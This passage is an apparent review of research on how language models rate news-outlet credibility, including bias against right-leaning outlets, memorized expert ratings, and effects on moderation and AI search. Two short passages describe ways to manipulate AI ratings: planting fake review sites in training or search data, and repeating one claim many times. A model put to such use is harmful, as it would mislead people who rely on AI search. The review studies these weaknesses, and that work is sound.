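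They compared these ratings with MBFC's, which served as the expert opinion, and with surveys that reported each political camp's views separately. The survey on the credibility of US outlets was a May 2025 YouGov poll of 2,211 adults. The table gives the correlations (ρ) for those outlets.

| | MBFC | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | All respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 | 0.23 |
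| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 | 0.08 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| MBFC | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 | 0.70 |

The models' ratings were much closer to MBFC's than to those of any part of the public, and closer to Democrats' ratings than to Republicans'. MBFC's ratings were also far closer to Democrats' than to Republicans'. Wenzel Neves and colleagues therefore suggest that the models look left-leaning because they follow the experts, not because they have a political stance of their own. The German results only partly support this pattern. The models again matched MBFC closely (0.86 to 0.93), but Llama's credibility ratings were closer to those of "liberal-right" respondents than to those of either left-wing group.

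The models' weak match with the public should be interpreted with caution. MBFC's ranking correlates at 0.80 or more with each model's and at 0.77 with the Independents'. If each model's ranking were the same in both comparisons, its correlation with the Independents' would have to be at least about 0.24, but the table's values range from −0.05 to 0.14. The likely reason is that the models rated factual reporting on MBFC's scale for one comparison and trustworthiness on YouGov's scale for the other. Unless there is an error in the calculations, the two questions must have produced quite different rankings, so the gap between 0.80 and 0.14 partly reflects the difference in questions, not only whose opinion the models share.

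The significance tests are also doubtful. Wenzel Neves and colleagues mark Llama's correlation of −0.24 with Republicans as significant but MBFC's correlation of −0.47 as not significant. These results can't both be right if they are based on the same 27 outlets.

Closeness to the experts can't explain Yang and Menczer's result, even if it explains this pattern, because their bias score already subtracts the experts' ratings. The seven models with a significant bias must therefore have favored left-leaning outlets more than the experts did. One possible reason is that the models' training text is more favorable to left-leaning outlets than the experts are, which would fit Yang and Menczer's idea that models summarize what others have written about an outlet. Neither study tested this. The studies also used different models, outlets and expert ratings, so both results can be correct.

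Wenzel Neves and colleagues qualify their own high correlations by warning that the expert ratings may have been in the models' training data. GPT-oss's explanations mentioned MBFC 88 times and AllSides, a company that rates media bias, 45 times. Llama's mentioned the two four times in total, and Mixtral's never did. The researchers conclude that two of the three models had been trained on the expert ratings. That goes a bit too far, since a model can mention MBFC without having memorized the grade it gave a particular outlet. But the grades are public, and a model could easily have memorized them for outlets as famous as CNN or Fox News. A correlation of 0.80 would then reflect recall of MBFC's opinion rather than an ability to judge outlets.

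Memorization is also a concern for Yang and Menczer's study, because MBFC's ratings make up a large part of their benchmark. But the extent of memorization can't have been very great. If the models had reliably remembered the experts' scores for thousands of sites, the average correlation would have been well above 0.50, and the study would have found little political bias.

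## What the findings mean for content moderation and AI search

Any lesson for platforms is an inference from Yang and Menczer's results, because they did not test a moderation system or a search engine. Their advice also became more cautious between versions. In the 2023 preprint, they offered ChatGPT's ratings as an affordable reference for researchers, fact-checkers and readers, and noted that platforms can demote or label low-credibility sources. In the 2025 paper, they still call the ratings affordable but caution against "relying solely on LLMs for information curation", that is, for choosing what information people see.

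Yang and Menczer found that the newer models matched the experts no better than ChatGPT had in 2023, and that most of them favored left-leaning outlets. By 2025, Google and Microsoft had built language models into their search engines, where a model helps select sources for people who never asked it for a rating. Unlike a researcher, who can check a doubtful rating before using it, these people see only the answer.

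### Turning ratings into decisions

A platform that demotes or labels outlets needs a cut-off rating. In the preprint, Yang and Menczer tested how well ChatGPT's ratings separated credible outlets from low-credibility ones, and found an AUC ("area under the curve") of 0.89. AUC is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen credible outlet above a randomly chosen low-credibility one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

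AUC is an easier test than correlation, so the AUC score can look far better than ChatGPT's correlation of 0.54 with the experts. AUC ignores pairs of sources that the experts put on the same side of the line between high and low credibility, such as two good newspapers, which are often the hardest to rank.

AUC also does not show where the platform should set its cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, ChatGPT's F1 score was 0.73 against NewsGuard's ratings and 0.63 against MBFC's. F1 combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). For a platform that flags unreliable outlets, precision is the share of flagged outlets that are unreliable, and recall is the share of unreliable outlets that the model flags.

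Take an invented platform with 1,000 outlets, 200 of them unreliable:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable outlets | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| Reliable outlets | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Recall is 150/200, or 75%. Precision is 150/230, or 65%, so 35% of the flags are wrong. F1 is 0.70, between the preprint's two figures.

The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how common unreliable outlets are. If only 40 of the 1,000 outlets were unreliable and the model made errors at the same rates, it would flag 30 unreliable outlets and 96 reliable ones, so 76% of its flags would be wrong. Lin and colleagues' list may contain a larger share of problematic sites than a platform's ordinary traffic does, so a larger share of flags could be wrong on a platform.

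Accuracy, the percentage of correct labels, can mislead for the same reason. Yang and Menczer cite an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which GPT-3.5 labeled 78.2% of domains correctly, while a method using web links and social media data got 81.9% right. On the invented platform, a system that never flagged anything would be 80% accurate.

A lower cut-off would produce fewer wrong flags but miss more unreliable outlets. The right balance depends on the penalty, because more mistakes are acceptable with a label that suggests readers check a source than with a rule that hides the source's posts.

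### Unfamiliar outlets and planted reviews

The 80 wrongly flagged outlets would lose readers. Right-leaning outlets would likely receive somewhat more than their share of these wrong flags because of the models' default bias.

A model may have no information about small outlets and so leave them unrated. A platform that takes no action on unrated sites will miss newly created fake newspapers, but demoting all unrated sites would penalize small local papers for being obscure. Changing the rating cut-off doesn't help with these sites, so a person or another system has to check them directly.

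Yang and Menczer worry that search engines will often encounter sites the model doesn't recognize, especially when people look up topics that attract misinformation. Forcing the model to answer anyway could spread claims from little-known, unreliable sources. The researchers suggest building systems that gather information about an unfamiliar outlet from the web before rating it.

Yang and Menczer warn that bad actors could manipulate models' ratings by setting up fake sites that review news sources, so that the reviews end up in training data. They did not test this. If models' ratings do summarize other people's descriptions of a source, obscure outlets would probably be the easiest to promote or smear, since a few fake reviews could make up most of the text about them. A model that searches the web could pick up the reviews without any retraining.

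### The case for keeping human raters

In 2023, the R Street Institute, a US think tank, published Eastwood's review of the preprint under the preprint's own title, *Large language models can rate news outlet credibility*. Eastwood recommends using ChatGPT alongside human raters, mainly because its ratings skew high. About 30% of them were 0.8, and ChatGPT rarely gave a 0, 0.5 or 1. Eastwood writes that the scores should ideally follow a normal distribution, with 0.5 the most common.

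If most outlets on a list are decent, most should score above the middle of the scale, so there is no good reason to expect scores to centre there. A skew towards high scores does matter for a cut-off, though, because an unreliable outlet overrated at 0.6 passes a threshold of 0.5.

Eastwood also misreads the preprint in two places. The review describes different results when a prompt compared two outlets at once, but Yang and Menczer only mentioned such comparisons as another possible method. It also says they found that older outlets get higher ratings. They noted only that ChatGPT described highly rated outlets as well established, which is not a measurement of age.

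The review's own small experiment is more useful. On July 20, 2023, ChatGPT rated the Brookings Institution 0.9–1.0 and four other policy organizations, including the Heritage Foundation and the Center for American Progress, 0.8–0.9. Eastwood repeated the prompt on August 1 and got different ratings, but the review doesn't include them.

Chance could explain the difference, since the ChatGPT website doesn't let users set the temperature to zero as Yang and Menczer did. OpenAI could also have updated the model in between. An update can still change the ratings when the temperature is zero, so a platform would have to keep using one version of the model or repeat its tests whenever the model changed. Eastwood's recommendation is sensible, though the instability is a better reason for it than the skew.

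### How readers respond to AI fact-checks

Even an accurate label helps only if readers use it well. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023, published in *PNAS* in 2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, including Yang and Menczer, tested how people respond to a model's fact-checks of individual headlines.

The researchers showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half true and half false, and evenly split between those favorable to Democrats and those favorable to Republicans. One group said whether they believed each headline, and another said whether they would share it. Within each group, some people saw no fact-check, some always saw one from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), some could click to see ChatGPT's, and some saw one written by a researcher.

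The main outcome was discernment, the percentage of true headlines a person believed (or would share) minus the percentage of false ones. The table shows the difference in discernment from the group with no fact-checks, in percentage points.

| | Belief | Sharing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's check always shown | −4.5 | −0.4 |
| ChatGPT's check optional | −0.3 | −0.7 |
| Human-written check | +18.1 | +9.0 |

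None of the four ChatGPT results was statistically significant, while both human results were. ChatGPT identified 18 of the 20 false headlines as false. But it identified only three of the 20 true headlines as true, called four false and was unsure about the other 13.

People's belief in true headlines fell by 12.8 points when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and their belief in false headlines rose by 9.1 points when it was unsure about them. The second result counts against the idea that a model can safely express doubt, though it comes from only two headlines. Correct checks of true headlines helped in one respect, raising people's willingness to share them by 11.1 points.

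Among people who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact checks, those who opened them were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones ChatGPT had correctly called false. The checks may not have caused this, because people may have opened them for headlines they already found convincing.

The advantage of the human-written checks also calls for caution. DeVerna and colleagues collected that group's data in 2024, a year after the others, so they did not randomly assign people between that group and the one with no checks. The human-written checks also gave a clear verdict every time, whereas ChatGPT's were uncertain for 15 of the 40 headlines. The comparison is therefore better evidence about clear, correct checks than about human authorship. A newer model that made fewer errors might do much better. The experiment suggests that a wrong outlet rating could do harm, which comparing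 ratings with expert scores can't detect.

### What AI search engines cite

In 2024, Google's AI search summaries recommended eating rocks, which Google blamed on low-quality sources. According to Yang and Menczer, leaked instructions for popular chatbots suggest that companies tell their models to consider a source's credibility when searching. The companies have not confirmed this, and it is unclear how the models apply such instructions.

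Looking at their citations is one way to find out what AI search systems do in practice. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analyzes 366,087 citations by 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The citations date from March to May 2025 and come from a website where people put their own questions to two AI search systems at a time and could vote for the better answer. About 9% of the citations went to news outlets.

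| Share of news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the 20 most-cited outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| To high-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| To left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| To right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Yang counted an outlet as high-quality if it scored above 0.5 on Lin and colleagues' list, and judged its political leaning by its Twitter audience. The systems rarely cited low-quality outlets, although indiatimes.com, the outlet Google's models cited most, counted as low-quality. The overall pattern is reassuring after the modest correlations in the rating study, because a search system doesn't need to rank thousands of outlets correctly if it mostly relies on a few famous ones. Reuters alone received 22.8% of the OpenAI models' news citations.

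Most of the remaining citations went to outlets near the political center. Yang calls the pattern a pronounced liberal bias, and still found it after adjusting for the kinds of questions people asked. Part of the bias could come from the systems avoiding low-quality sites, since the experts give right-leaning outlets lower scores on average. Yang also can't tell how much of it comes from the language model and how much from the search engine that supplies the model with pages.

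Users didn't seem to mind which outlets the systems cited. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news and the user picked a winner, neither the quality nor the leaning of the outlets had a significant effect on the choice. People preferred longer answers. A company that tunes its system to please users therefore has little reason to improve the sources it cites.

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search systems with ordinary Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. The AI systems cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 on a page of ordinary results. Of all the domains, 37% appeared only in AI search. Yet the AI systems did no better than Google and Bing on credibility, political neutrality or avoiding malicious sites.

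The credibility comparison is shaky because it relies on MBFC's ratings and a few sites dominate it. Wikipedia, which the researchers scored slightly below the midpoint, made up about a third of all appearances by rated domains. Gemini's average was low in large part because it cited Wikipedia so often. Bing scored highest largely because 28% of its rated results were pages on bing.com, so its score is weak evidence of better journalism. The finding about the number of sources is more solid, and it means that each bad choice matters more when there are four links instead of ten.

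### Whether better sources bring better answers

A reputable outlet can still be the wrong source for a particular question. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models to judge claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated on a six-point scale. They scored each model by its average F1 across the six labels.

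Without search, standard models scored only about 0.1 to 0.3. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, but Gemini models did worse with search than without it. The GPT models mostly cited sources that NewsGuard rates highly, while the Gemini models rarely cited anything. Better-rated sources therefore went with better answers, but other differences between the systems could explain the result. The GPT models also linked to PolitiFact's article on the claim in about 45% of their answers, so their improvement may come more from finding the published verdict than from choosing reputable sites in general.

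DeVerna and colleagues then gave the models summaries of PolitiFact articles from a database they had built. Scores rose by 233% on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. But the summaries included PolitiFact's verdicts, so a model mainly had to find the right summary and copy the label. This is a good way to answer questions that fact-checkers have already settled, but it shows little about how a model would judge a new claim.

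Yang and Menczer similarly suggest giving a search model the credibility ratings of the outlets it draws on, along with their pages, or training it on those ratings. Either would probably improve its judgment of rated outlets, but the platform would still depend on experts to produce and update the ratings.

### When the source's name sways the model

An AI search system often finds pages that disagree and has to choose between them. A model's rating of a source in isolation may not predict that choice. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of a fictional person, place or thing. They attributed the tables to invented sources so the models could not rely on what they had learned about real ones.

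Most models favored government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. But when the researchers showed the social media user's table twice, all 13 models favored it over the government's. Someone might therefore be able to mislead a search engine by publishing many copies of the same claim, even without a reputable site.

Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which source was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the model stated the same preference it had shown when choosing between tables, but significantly more strongly. In 38, it stated the opposite preference. These results are a direct reason for caution about Yang and Menczer's method, although the comparisons included traits such as a person's age as well as types of source.

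A real outlet's name can also outweigh an article's content. Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, had 12 models choose among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on each of 3,855 news events. Swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed which ones the models chose. Right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. So some of the apparent preference for left-leaning content is a preference for particular outlets, and a test that uses only outlet names can't separate that from a reaction to the articles.

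Differences in setup may explain why these results seem to conflict with those of Ashkinaze and colleagues, whose models barely favored reliable sites. Those models had already given their own answers, whereas Schuster and colleagues' models had no prior knowledge of the fictional facts, and Khan and colleagues asked models to choose between articles. A source's name probably matters most when the model has little other information or when the question is about quality.

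To compare the influence of an outlet's name with that of evidence, Liao and Cao wrote a well-sourced version of each article and a version with anonymous sources and sensational wording, then put both under different mastheads. In their main model, the outlet's name influenced the credibility judgment about 1.8 times as much as the quality of the evidence. The model rated even the badly sourced version credible under a reputable name, with odds of about 5 to 1. A copied masthead would easily fool a moderation system built on such a model.

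Instructions can help, but the wording seems to matter. Khan and colleagues told models not to favor any source, which did little and sometimes strengthened the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. Liao and Cao told their model to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet, which cut the effect of the outlet's name by 89%. But that instruction also tells the model to disregard the outlet's record, which is useful evidence when an article makes claims that neither the model nor the reader can check.
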